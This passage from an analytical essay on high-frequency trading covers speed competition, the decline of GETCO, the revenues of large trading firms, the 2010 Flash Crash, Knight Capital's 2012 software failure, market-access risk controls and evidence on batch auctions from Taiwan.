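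(1 − *k* + *g*) × *L* + *s*

The table starts from a lead of 10 microseconds and assumes that rivals close half the gap each year.

| Year | One-off gain (*s* = 0, *g* = 0) | Maintained lead (*s* = 5, *g* = 0) | Self-feeding lead (*s* = 0, *g* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 10 | 17.3 |

A lead grows by itself only if *g* is larger than *k*, meaning that the lead pays for improvements faster than rivals can copy them. If *g* is smaller, the lead settles at *s*/(*k* − *g*) and fades once the spending stops.

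A firm that stays ahead for years could have either a maintained lead or a self-feeding one. A rival that matched the leader's spending would catch up if the lead were maintained but fall further behind if it were self-feeding. A self-feeding lead should also raise the leader's share of the industry's revenue year after year. Growth in the leader's own revenue proves little, since revenue may have risen across the industry.

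Most of the evidence on speed itself suggests that firms have to work to keep a lead, and that it doesn't grow on its own. In Stockholm, the fastest reaction times fell sharply over four years, but revenue did not become more concentrated, although that measure can't show whether the same firm stayed on top. Some firms also changed rank when the exchange sold a faster connection. On the Chicago route, the first microwave users lost their lead after about two years, once anyone could subscribe to the same price data.

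A speed lead in trading could not compound for long, because signals can't travel faster than light and a lead of a few microseconds is already enough to win almost every race. A compounding advantage would have to be in something else, such as capital, data or customers.

### GETCO falls behind

GETCO, a Chicago firm, was one of the largest high-frequency traders of the 2000s. Its revenue peaked at $1.2 billion in 2008, according to City AM's *High-frequency trading firm Getco struggles*. The firm was private, but it had to publish its accounts when it agreed to merge with Knight Capital, a listed company that handled orders for retail brokers. The table shows GETCO's trading revenue, taken from the annual accounts it filed and its half-year *Consolidated Statements of Comprehensive (Loss) Income*.

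| Period | Trading revenue |
|---|---|
| 2010 | $865 million |
| 2011 | $893 million |
| 2012 | $526 million |
| First half of 2013 | $240 million |

GETCO's profit fell faster than its revenue, from $134.8 million in the first nine months of 2011 to $24.6 million in the same period of 2012. In those nine months of 2012 it spent more than three times as much on colocation and fast data lines as in the whole of 2008, when its revenue peaked. Its staff had grown from 189 to 409.

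Fox Business' *High-Speed Trader Getco Reveals 82% Dive in Profits* attributes the drop to lower trading volume and stronger competition. Lower volume hurts every firm, so a loss of market share suggests competition. Themis Trading, a brokerage, found in the merged company's filings that GETCO's share of US stock trading had fallen from as much as 19% in 2009 to about 3% in the second quarter of 2013. The share of all HFT firms together fell much less, from 61% in 2009 to 51% in 2012, according to a consultancy's estimate in Markets Media's *Getco Knight Merger Casts Spotlight on Automated Trading*. Most of the share GETCO lost therefore probably went to other fast firms. In the second quarter of 2013, its market-making business took in $118.4 million and spent $120.3 million.

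None of these documents gives reaction times, so GETCO may have stayed just as fast while its rivals caught up, or it may have fallen behind them. Either would fit a lead that a firm has to work to keep. The figures are hard to reconcile with a lead that grows by building on itself, since GETCO had the revenue, the staff and several years' start, and was still spending heavily on speed.

Other firms were struggling too. GETCO said in its merger filing that some competitors were reconsidering whether they could compete in every market, and that some had closed or cut back. Knight nearly went bankrupt in August 2012 after faulty software lost it about $440 million, and GETCO helped rescue it. That December, Finextra reported that GETCO had beaten Virtu, another HFT firm, in a bidding war for Knight. The merger created KCG on 1 July 2013. In its first annual report, KCG treated the deal as a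 purchase of Knight by GETCO.

Virtu bought KCG in 2017 and ITG, a broker for large investors, in 2019. It then owned what remained of two of the best-known trading firms of the earlier period. Even so, its adjusted revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $467 million, according to Associated Press' *Virtu Financial* (2025). Hudson River Trading, a New York firm that also started in HFT, had revenue of $3.7 billion in the same quarter (Disruption Banking, 2025). The two firms may define revenue slightly differently, but that can't account for an eightfold difference.

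Virtu's new chief executive, Aaron Simons, told investors that the firm would now grow by spending on infrastructure, hiring and expanding its capital base. On the earnings call, Virtu Financial (2025) gave a range of $6 million to $10 million a day for its trading income and said it was aiming for the upper end. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $7.3 million per trading day.

### What a rival could and couldn't buy

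By 2013 a new firm could buy nearly all the physical parts of a fast trading system. The fastest connections and a cabinet at the New York Stock Exchange now cost about $607,000 a year, a trivial sum for a firm that earns billions. But buying the equipment does not seem to be enough to keep up, since relatively few firms are near the front. In Stockholm, where any firm could rent space beside the exchange, newcomers to a stock were still far slower than established firms.

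Vendors don't sell the programs that decide which news matters and how it changes what a share is worth, so a rival has to write them itself or hire people who know how. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, reports that Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, paid its staff an average of more than $2 million each for 2025. Because firms compete for engineers, some of what a firm earns from speed, or from any other strength, goes to employees who could take their skills elsewhere.

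Rivals can copy a trading firm's cables more easily than they can win its customers. Many American retail brokers send their clients' share orders to a trading firm instead of an exchange. Small investors seldom know that a price is about to move, so trading with them is safer than posting offers to everyone. Most of these orders never join an exchange's queue, so nobody races for them. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of US retail stock trades, according to Sing Tao Daily's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

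Rivals can still bid for these customers. Trading firms paid brokers $1.1 billion for retail orders in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged*. Citadel Securities paid $282 million of this for orders in options alone, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price. Brokers had sent out far more options orders than a year earlier. A firm that stopped paying would presumably lose the orders, so this advantage also needs constant spending. But a newcomer would have to match the leaders' scale and reliability as well as their payments.

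### Record revenues and a record loss

The largest trading firms are private, and most recent figures come from unnamed people who have seen the accounts. Those figures suggest the industry is far larger than it was when GETCO competed in it.

| Firm | 2025 | April to June 2026 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | – | Over $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | About $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion | Over $21 billion by the end of September |
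| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion | Over $15 billion by the end of September |

Jane Street's 2025 total comes from documents that Sen (2026) of Reuters saw, and Hudson River's comes from Finance News Network's *Jane Street Sets New Trading Revenue Record*. Citadel Securities made $9.7 billion in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). The second-quarter figures are from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026). Citadel Securities' nine-month total is from Sing Tao Daily, and Hudson River's is from a Bloomberg report of 25 November that Davies cites.

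Jane Street's total for 2026 includes a loss of about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade and a larger sum than Citadel Securities' revenue for all of 2025. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) traces part of the loss to wrong bets on Asian shares and part to Jane Street's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI companies and had run into trouble. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, wrote in an internal note about the loss that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever". The business that depends most on speed therefore seems to have done well despite the firm's overall loss, though Batty gave no figures and "short-term" may mean minutes as easily as microseconds.

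Revenue at the other two firms also swung sharply. Hudson River made $6.4 billion in the first quarter and $11.4 billion in the second. Its third-quarter revenue works out to roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, about the same as a year earlier. Citadel Securities' revenue halved between the second quarter and the third, to about $3.4 billion. Changes in the firms' speed are unlikely to explain such large swings within a few months.

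### How little the totals say about speed

Volatile markets explain much of the increase. Investors kept changing their minds about AI companies, interest rates and war in the Middle East. Davies points out that a market maker tends to profit when prices swing back and forth without a lasting trend, because it buys when others are selling and sells when they return. In a long rise or fall, it tends to lose money. Volatility also raises the return to speed, since more price jumps mean more races. The totals can't show how much each effect contributed.

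Firms also earn more when they can put more money at risk. Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026), and has added strategies that hold positions for longer. Jane Street holds some positions for weeks or months, and buying a few microseconds late makes almost no difference to trades that long.

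A firm can make a lot of money without racing. Quadrature, a London firm with 246 employees, looks for small mispricings that correct over hours or days. It made $8.7 billion in its latest reported year, according to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*. That is more than the highest estimate of the total value of latency races in the world's stock markets in 2018.

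Some of Jane Street's reported revenue comes from gains on long-term investments rather than ordinary trading. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that rising valuations of the firm's stakes in private companies lifted its 2025 profits. One of those companies is the AI developer Anthropic.

Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich that non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025. About $84 billion came from trading and investing their own money, and $30 billion from market making. Aquilina and colleagues' central estimates for latency races in shares, about $5 billion for 2018 and $7 billion for 2020, are only 4% and 6% of that total. Even if races in futures, currencies and bonds tripled the larger estimate to $21 billion, it would be less than a fifth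 of the industry's revenue.

The comparison is rough because the years differ and nobody has measured races in those other markets. It also leaves out the value of speed to market makers in protecting their own offers. Firms may therefore need speed to earn much of the $30 billion, but if every serious competitor has to be fast, speed doesn't explain why one makes ten times as much as another.

### From faster cables to bigger computers

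Trading firms now compete heavily on computing power. Machine-learning models can help a firm predict prices over seconds, hours or days, but training them takes many specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* compares what firms disclose on their websites and in job advertisements. XTX Markets, a British firm, reports over 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024. Jane Street reports "tens of thousands" and has signed contracts reportedly worth $19 billion with two cloud providers, CoreWeave and Crusoe. Hudson River has built a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain.

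The sums are much larger than in the microwave race, where a small firm with a clever route could beat a rich one. Jane Street's two contracts are worth over 100 times the estimated cost of building all 15 networks between Chicago and New Jersey, though they will presumably run for several years and may serve more than one purpose. Few firms could sign them without large profits from elsewhere.

A self-reinforcing lead seems most plausible in prediction. A firm can spend its profits on computers that improve its predictions, and better predictions bring more profits. Unlike reaction time, prediction has no known limit close to what firms have already achieved.

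If speed started this process at any firm, Hudson River is the best candidate. It began in HFT, and a firm that was making money from fast trades in 2010 could spend it on researchers and computers, and hold larger positions, without giving outside investors a share. The software and data connections it built for fast trading would also have been useful for slower strategies. Profits from a maintained lead in speed could therefore have paid for a self-feeding lead in something else.

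GETCO's history is evidence against this as a general rule. It earned more than most firms from the early speed races but stopped growing within a few years. Virtu, which now owns GETCO's successor, earns a fraction of what Hudson River does. Some of the largest trading firms of 2026 began as speed specialists, but looking only at them leaves out the specialists that shrank, closed or sold themselves.

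Firms also had other ways to become large. Quadrature's founders came from the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2010 and built their business on predictions over hours and days. Jane Street grew up trading exchange-traded funds, where working out what a basket of investments is worth matters at least as much as reacting first. New rules after the 2008 financial crisis limited the risks that banks could take, which left more business for firms of every kind. Firms could also raise capital from investors instead of earning it through fast trading. Jane Street sold $14.6 billion of bonds in August 2026, just after its record loss, to buyers that included Fidelity and Pacific Investment Management. But lenders like a long record of profits, and for some firms fast trading must have supplied part of that record.

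Early speed profits were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for later success, though they probably helped some firms a good deal. Measuring how much they helped would require a firm's profits since about 2008, broken down by how long it held each position. The firms have these records but have not published them.

It is also uncertain whether the newer advantages are self-reinforcing. Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities together took more than half of the $114 billion in 2025 revenue, if Crisil counts revenue as they do. But rivals can rent computers just as they once rented space on radio towers, and more capital does not always bring proportionally more profit. Quadrature returned all its outside investors' money in 2018 because it concluded that growing further could reduce its returns. In the earlier formula, *g* may shrink as a firm grows. In 2025, a record year,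 the industry's revenue rose by 45% but Citadel Securities' rose by only 25%, so that firm's share fell.

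## What happened to human control

People at high-frequency firms no longer approve individual trades, but they still write the trading programs, set their limits and stop them when something goes wrong. Two failures in American markets in 2010 and 2012 exposed weaknesses in how people did these jobs, and regulators then added or tightened many of the safeguards now in force.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

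On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini future fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. Share prices fell and recovered with it, and the episode became known as the Flash Crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report that September. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces its central passage. The regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed. The company had set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings.

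The company had made a sale of this size within the previous year. That time, its traders entered some orders by hand and used several programs that accounted for price, time and volume, and they took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the company used one program, set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes.

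Trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program's target for the next minute is to sell 1,800. If fast firms pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, though no new buyer has arrived. Something like this happened on 6 May, when HFT firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 pm but their combined holding never rose far above 3,000 or 4,000.

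The table lists the main events in New York time. The entry for the end of the selling program comes from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the other entries come from the official report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
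| 2:41–2:44 | HFT firms sell about 2,000 of the E-mini contracts they have just bought |
| 2:45:28 | Buying orders for the E-mini are down to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the fall |

### What the fast firms contributed

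*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, with a code for each account. The researchers picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, then classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other nearly 200 as slower intermediaries.

Neither the high-frequency accounts nor the slower ones could have absorbed the sale. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000, leaving 30,000 for others to hold. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower ones never more than 1,500. Traders who could hold larger positions bought most of the rest and probably sold shares to offset the risk, which would have spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

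As prices fell, the high-frequency accounts traded much as they had on the previous three days, when they tended to act just before the price moved. On those days they accounted for 34% of all buying that accepted the best available offer, but 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before the price went up. Kirilenko and colleagues regard this as consistent with sniping. On a calm day, such trading moves the price slightly sooner than it otherwise would. On 6 May, however, the accounts sold about 2,000 contracts in this way as buyers were disappearing, nearly twice the number of contracts buyers were still bidding for when the exchange paused trading.

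In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that HFT firms "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published version, they noted only that the firms' sales coincided with further large price falls. The evidence that the firms didn't start the crash is fairly strong, since they behaved as usual and the fund company did not. Their contribution is harder to measure because nobody can observe how far the price would have dropped without them.

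The regulators drew on an early version of the same research, so their official report isn't independent confirmation. The fund company's part has also been disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program never sent orders that would trade immediately. A later study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders did.

### The five-second pause

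Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. CME, which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard against this called Stop Logic. It paused trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6%. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then resumed with an auction that set a single starting price.

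The E-mini reached its low of 1,056 points at 2:45:28, when the five-second pause began, according to figures from CME Group. Five seconds is long enough for a person to press a button, but hardly long enough to find out why the whole market is falling. Trading programs had plenty of time to send new orders. The pause was therefore under human control mainly in the sense that people had designed it in advance.

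While trading was stopped, nobody could gain by selling a microsecond before anyone else, and buyers could add orders without another firm immediately trading against them. The 2014 draft recommends wider use of such pauses for this reason. A frequent batch auction applies the same idea all day. The price rose after the pause even though the fund company's program kept selling for more than five minutes, so the recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping. This suggests buyers had returned, though one episode isn't enough to establish whether they would have returned without the pause.

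No similar pause protected individual shares, and some of their prices kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms had switched off their own programs. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the official report's explanation that firms used automatic stops to avoid trading on faulty data. Prices that moved so violently looked like faulty data. Each stop made sense for the firm using it, but together the stops removed buyers when they were most needed. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro also said that some HFT firms had pulled back or left the market entirely, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*.

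### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

Knight updated the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges, so that the firm could take part in a new service for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its computers. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it hadn't tested whether the feature still worked.

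In late July 2012, a technician installed the update on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody did. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders long after customers had received their shares.

Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

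Staff had several chances to notice the fault. Between about 8:01 am and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw on a monitoring screen that large holdings were building up. But the screen didn't show the firm's limits or send warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

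The technology team then looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and this was a bigger problem than human reaction time. Because the program ran so fast, each minute of hesitation cost an average of about $10 million.

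An automatic limit would have acted much sooner. The unwanted shares gathered in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the program sending the orders. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate the account would have passed its limit in under a second, though it may have taken longer at first, when only one server was faulty. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

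Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when its staff accidentally left test data in a system that then quoted prices to the market. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether a different one might also send out bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the later accident had cost.

### A safeguard that every firm must run

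Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and its first requirements took effect in July 2011. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the rule covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, including firms that trade only with their own money. The rule's checks must run automatically before the broker sends an order to the market.

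Brokers' controls must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is wrong or the order repeats an earlier one. Each firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

A check takes time, assumed in the table to be one microsecond. Six equally fast firms are again racing for £1,200 an hour, with delays that have a standard deviation of one microsecond. Income is shown before subtracting the £200 an hour that each firm spends on speed.

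| Who runs the check | This firm's share of races | This firm's income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17% | £200 |
| Only this firm | 3.5% | £42 |
| Everybody | 17% | £200 |
| Everybody except this firm | 45% | £540 |

A firm that ran the check alone would lose nearly four-fifths of its income and could no longer cover the cost of speed. If every firm ran it, none would lose races because of it, and in the sniping model the spread wouldn't change either. A common rule can therefore make such a precaution almost free.

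The last row shows why such a rule needs enforcement. When every other firm runs the check, a firm that secretly drops it more than doubles its income, and rivals can't see inside its computers. Annual certification and testing give managers a reason to keep the checks running. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, says the chief executive's certification should be based on periodic tests. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register, so they can be identified even though they approve no trades.

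The checks also have to take about the same time at every firm. If one firm can run them half a microsecond faster, it gains a lead, so firms will spend money on speeding them up too. Exchanges can avoid most of this by running checks themselves, because a trading firm can't skip a check inside the exchange or buy a faster version of it. The CFTC requires futures exchanges to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders.

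A rule that required a person to approve every order would slow all firms, so it might not favour any of them. But the market would lose much of what it gained by replacing people with machines. A one-microsecond check also delays all firms, but the market keeps nearly all of that gain.

Competition over speed doesn't explain every missing safeguard. The SEC's findings on Knight describe untested software, incomplete records and an installation that nobody reviewed, and don't suggest that the firm left out checks to save microseconds. Knight also had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, since it bore the $460 million loss. A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, but firms can still neglect them.

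### Pauses, price bands and kill switches

Pre-trade checks would probably have prevented Knight's accident, but they would not have stopped the Flash Crash. The fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and its program split the sale into orders of ordinary size. The danger came from the effect of the whole sale on a weak market, which a check on each order could not detect. Market-wide safeguards have to respond to prices and trading conditions.

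Soon after the crash, the SEC and the exchanges arranged circuit breakers for individual stocks, which paused trading when a price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. These circuit breakers act only after the price has moved. Exchanges later introduced price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevent trades outside a set range around a stock's recent price. A band would have blocked the 6 May trades at prices 60% away from earlier ones.

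Markets also need to coordinate their pauses, because traders can move their selling from one market to another. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits for shares and the futures based on them, and to make wider use of short pauses like its own.

Even coordinated limits can fail to stop an accident like Knight's. In most of the 154 stocks, its trading probably didn't move the price by 10% within five minutes, so a circuit breaker wouldn't have halted trading. The losses added up across many stocks, and only Knight could see all its holdings together.

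A kill switch lets a broker or exchange cancel a firm's outstanding orders and block new ones. It limits the damage from a fault that nobody predicted, but somebody must decide to use it or set a rule that triggers it. It also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. At Knight, a kill switch used after five minutes would not have prevented a large loss.

Exchanges are still revising who may use these controls. In March 2025, the New York Stock Exchange stopped floor brokers from setting limits or using kill switches on orders they sent under another member firm's identifier, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Speeds Up Brokers' Safety Nets on the Floor* (2025). If the person watching an order can't stop it, finding someone who can takes time. The exchange restored and widened the brokers' powers a year later, with three exceptions, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers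 Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026).

The market access rule has been more stable. In September 2025 the SEC extended the rule's record-keeping requirements unchanged, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025).

### What a limit can't recognise

How well an automatic limit works depends on the number someone chooses for it. A limit that is too low blocks legitimate orders and may tempt staff to raise it, while one that is too high lets mistakes through. In its 2024 guidance, FINRA criticised firms that set price and size limits without considering how much trading a stock could absorb, and it wanted firms to make sure that temporary changes to a limit didn't become permanent. It also criticised firms that left whole types of order out of their checks. Knight had a similar gap. It capped prices on many orders at 9.5% from the market, but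 the cap didn't cover the 212 orders behind the accident because they had arrived before the market opened.

Limits on orders also offer little protection against a bad investment that a firm intends to make, because each order behind a losing position can have a sensible price and size. Jane Street's loss in July 2026 was more than 30 times Knight's, but the reported causes were investment decisions, not a runaway program. A limit on the firm's total holdings may help, but only if managers set it low enough to prevent a position they would later regret.

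Human control is also harder to maintain when a trading program changes after people approve it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that existing trading controls restrict what a program may do but don't detect whether its strategy has drifted from the one people tested. A model that retrains every month could start taking different risks while every order stayed within its limits. Aldridge and Krawciw propose measuring how the program's decisions respond to costs and raising an alarm when that pattern changes. Their demonstration uses invented data, so it shows that a firm could calculate this measure, but not that the alarm would work in a real market.

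A firm's own controls also can't detect what its competitors are doing. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated two trading programs and found that the risk of both suffering large losses at once rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress. Those figures depend on the simulation's settings, but the underlying problem appeared in a real market during the Flash Crash, when each firm that switched off its programs was following its own safety rules.

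## Changing the rules so that speed stops paying

Price limits and kill switches contain the damage when fast trading goes wrong, but they don't stop firms from racing. To change the race, an exchange has to change how it ranks incoming messages. It can collect orders and clear them together (batching), delay some or all of them for a set time (a "speed bump"), or sell the right to go first (a priority auction).

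The table applies these rules to the example from the sniping model. In that example, six equally fast firms follow a share, and investors pay £1,200 an hour because public news keeps making offers stale.

| Rule | What happens to the stale offer | Half-spread | Where the £1,200 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A sniper takes it five times in six | 1p | Firms spend it on speed |
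| Batch auctions | Its owner cancels in time | Close to zero | Investors keep it |
| The same delay for every message | A sniper takes it five times in six | 1p | Firms spend it on speed |
| A delay only for orders that take an offer | Its owner cancels in time | Close to zero | Investors keep it |
| Auctioned priority | The firm that bought priority decides | 1p | The exchange collects it |

### Clearing orders in batches

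In a frequent batch auction, the exchange divides the day into short intervals, say a tenth of a second each. Traders send the same kinds of orders as before, and each order stays open until it trades or its owner cancels it. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up the buy and sell orders, finds a price at which the two sides match, and carries out every trade at that price. It then publishes the results and starts the next interval.

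Arriving earlier within an interval brings no advantage. Budish would still let an order left over from an earlier interval go ahead of a new one at the same price. In the version Aldridge describes, orders at the clearing price share the available trades in proportion to their size.

Suppose the news that raises the share's value from 100p to 103p arrives halfway through an interval. All six firms react within microseconds, but the exchange won't match any orders for another 50 milliseconds. By then the market maker has cancelled its offer at 101p and the five snipers have nothing to buy. If the news arrives too late for anyone to respond before the auction, nobody can snipe. When all the firms are equally fast, the market maker never loses money on public news, so competition pushes the half-spread towards zero.

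### When a lead still matters

A fast firm can still respond to news for a short period near the end of each interval when a slow one can't. Suppose the fast firm needs 30 microseconds to respond and the slow one 40, and an interval lasts 100 milliseconds. Both can respond to news that arrives more than 40 microseconds before the auction, and neither can respond to news in the last 30, so the fast firm has an advantage only in the 10 microseconds between, or one ten-thousandth of the interval. With 60 price jumps an hour, a jump would fall in that window about once in 20 trading days. The fast firm never has this advantage when the news is the exchange's own prices, because everyone receives those at the start of the interval.

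The next table shows the most that sniping could be worth in the running example, assuming the market maker is slow and one faster firm takes every stale offer it can.

| Lead | Auction every millisecond | Auction every 100 milliseconds | Auction every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | £18 an hour | 18p an hour | Under 1p an hour |
| 2 milliseconds | £1,200 an hour | £36 an hour | 72p an hour |

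A firm would not pay £200 an hour for a lead that earns 18p. But auctions must not be too frequent. The first microwave users were about 2 milliseconds ahead of cable, and auctions every millisecond would have left that lead with all its value.

Even these sums are too high if two or more fast firms see the news in time. Under continuous trading, they would race to buy at 101p. In an auction they have to outbid each other, and each will pay up to 103p, so the slow market maker sells its shares for about what they are worth. A fast firm therefore profits from its lead only when no other firm sees the news in time, and the six leading firms in London were so close in speed that this would seldom have happened.

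Batching also makes safeguards cheaper. Budish cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that trading programs do less error-checking so that they run faster. A one-microsecond risk check cost a firm nearly four-fifths of its income when its rivals skipped the check. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the same check would make an order miss an auction's deadline about once in 100,000 times.

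Traders with private information would still profit. In the earlier example with 12 such traders an hour, batching would reduce the half-spread from 1.125p to about 0.27p.

### The cost of waiting

An investor who wants to trade at once waits half an interval on average. In a simulation in Aldridge's companion paper, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), traders as a group did 52% better on an ordinary exchange than in batch auctions, partly because of this wait. But about five traders arrived in each interval of that simulation, while in the running example an investor arrives every 30 seconds, or once every 300 auctions. The average wait in the example is 50 milliseconds, a quarter of the time a person needs to press a button.

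Batching also delays new prices, since no trade can happen between auctions. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu (2017) in which, if news arrives at unpredictable times, the best trading frequency is far higher than the frequency of news. This is a strong argument against holding an auction every minute, but a weaker one against holding one every tenth of a second, because a share whose price jumps once a minute would still have 600 auctions between jumps.

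### Taiwan gives up its batches

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that relied mainly on batch auctions, held every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The switch let researchers compare the two designs in a real market, although it was the reverse of the proposed reform and came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Aldridge reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found evidence favouring continuous trading. Under continuous trading, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade, their prices reflected information better, and their value rose relative to what the researchers would have expected. The prices of large companies' shares became only marginally more efficient. However, faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks.

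Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest companies and found a less favourable result. They matched each company with a similar one in South Korea, where the pandemic took a similar course, and left out the most turbulent months. The table gives their average full spreads in basis points.

| | Batches | Continuous trading | Change relative to Korea |
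|---|---|---|---|
| Spread that investors paid | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |
| Part lost to price moves within 15 seconds | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36.4% |
| Part that traders posting offers kept | 17.7 | 15.1 | −10.9% |

The second row shows what the sniping model predicts. Once trading was continuous, traders who posted offers lost much more to price moves just after a trade. But the rest of their costs and profits shrank, which Indriawan and colleagues suggest happened because market makers could get rid of unwanted shares at any moment instead of once every five seconds. The first effect was larger in the heavily traded stocks, so investors paid more there, while the two effects cancelled out in the least traded third of the sample. Tests of how well prices reflected information gave mixed results.

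A third study, Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported narrower spreads, higher volume and more stable prices after the switch. Citadel Securities is one of the market makers whose business the reform would change, so its finding deserves less weight than the academic ones.

The two academic studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that continuous trading did more good, or less harm, in thinly traded shares than in heavily traded ones. Races are probably most common in heavily traded shares, so batching should help most there.

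Neither study shows what much faster auctions would do. Five seconds is 50 times as long as a tenth of a second, and much of the benefit of ending batch auctions may have come from shorter waits. Aldridge cites an earlier study, Twu and Wang (2018), which found that Taiwan's market worked better overall, though not on every measure, after the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five.

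Taiwan also taxes share sales at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers. Race profits in London were only about 0.02% of the value traded in races, so a tax that high would have made most London races unprofitable. Continuous trading might therefore cause more sniping in a market without the tax than it did in Taiwan.

### European auctions with borrowed prices

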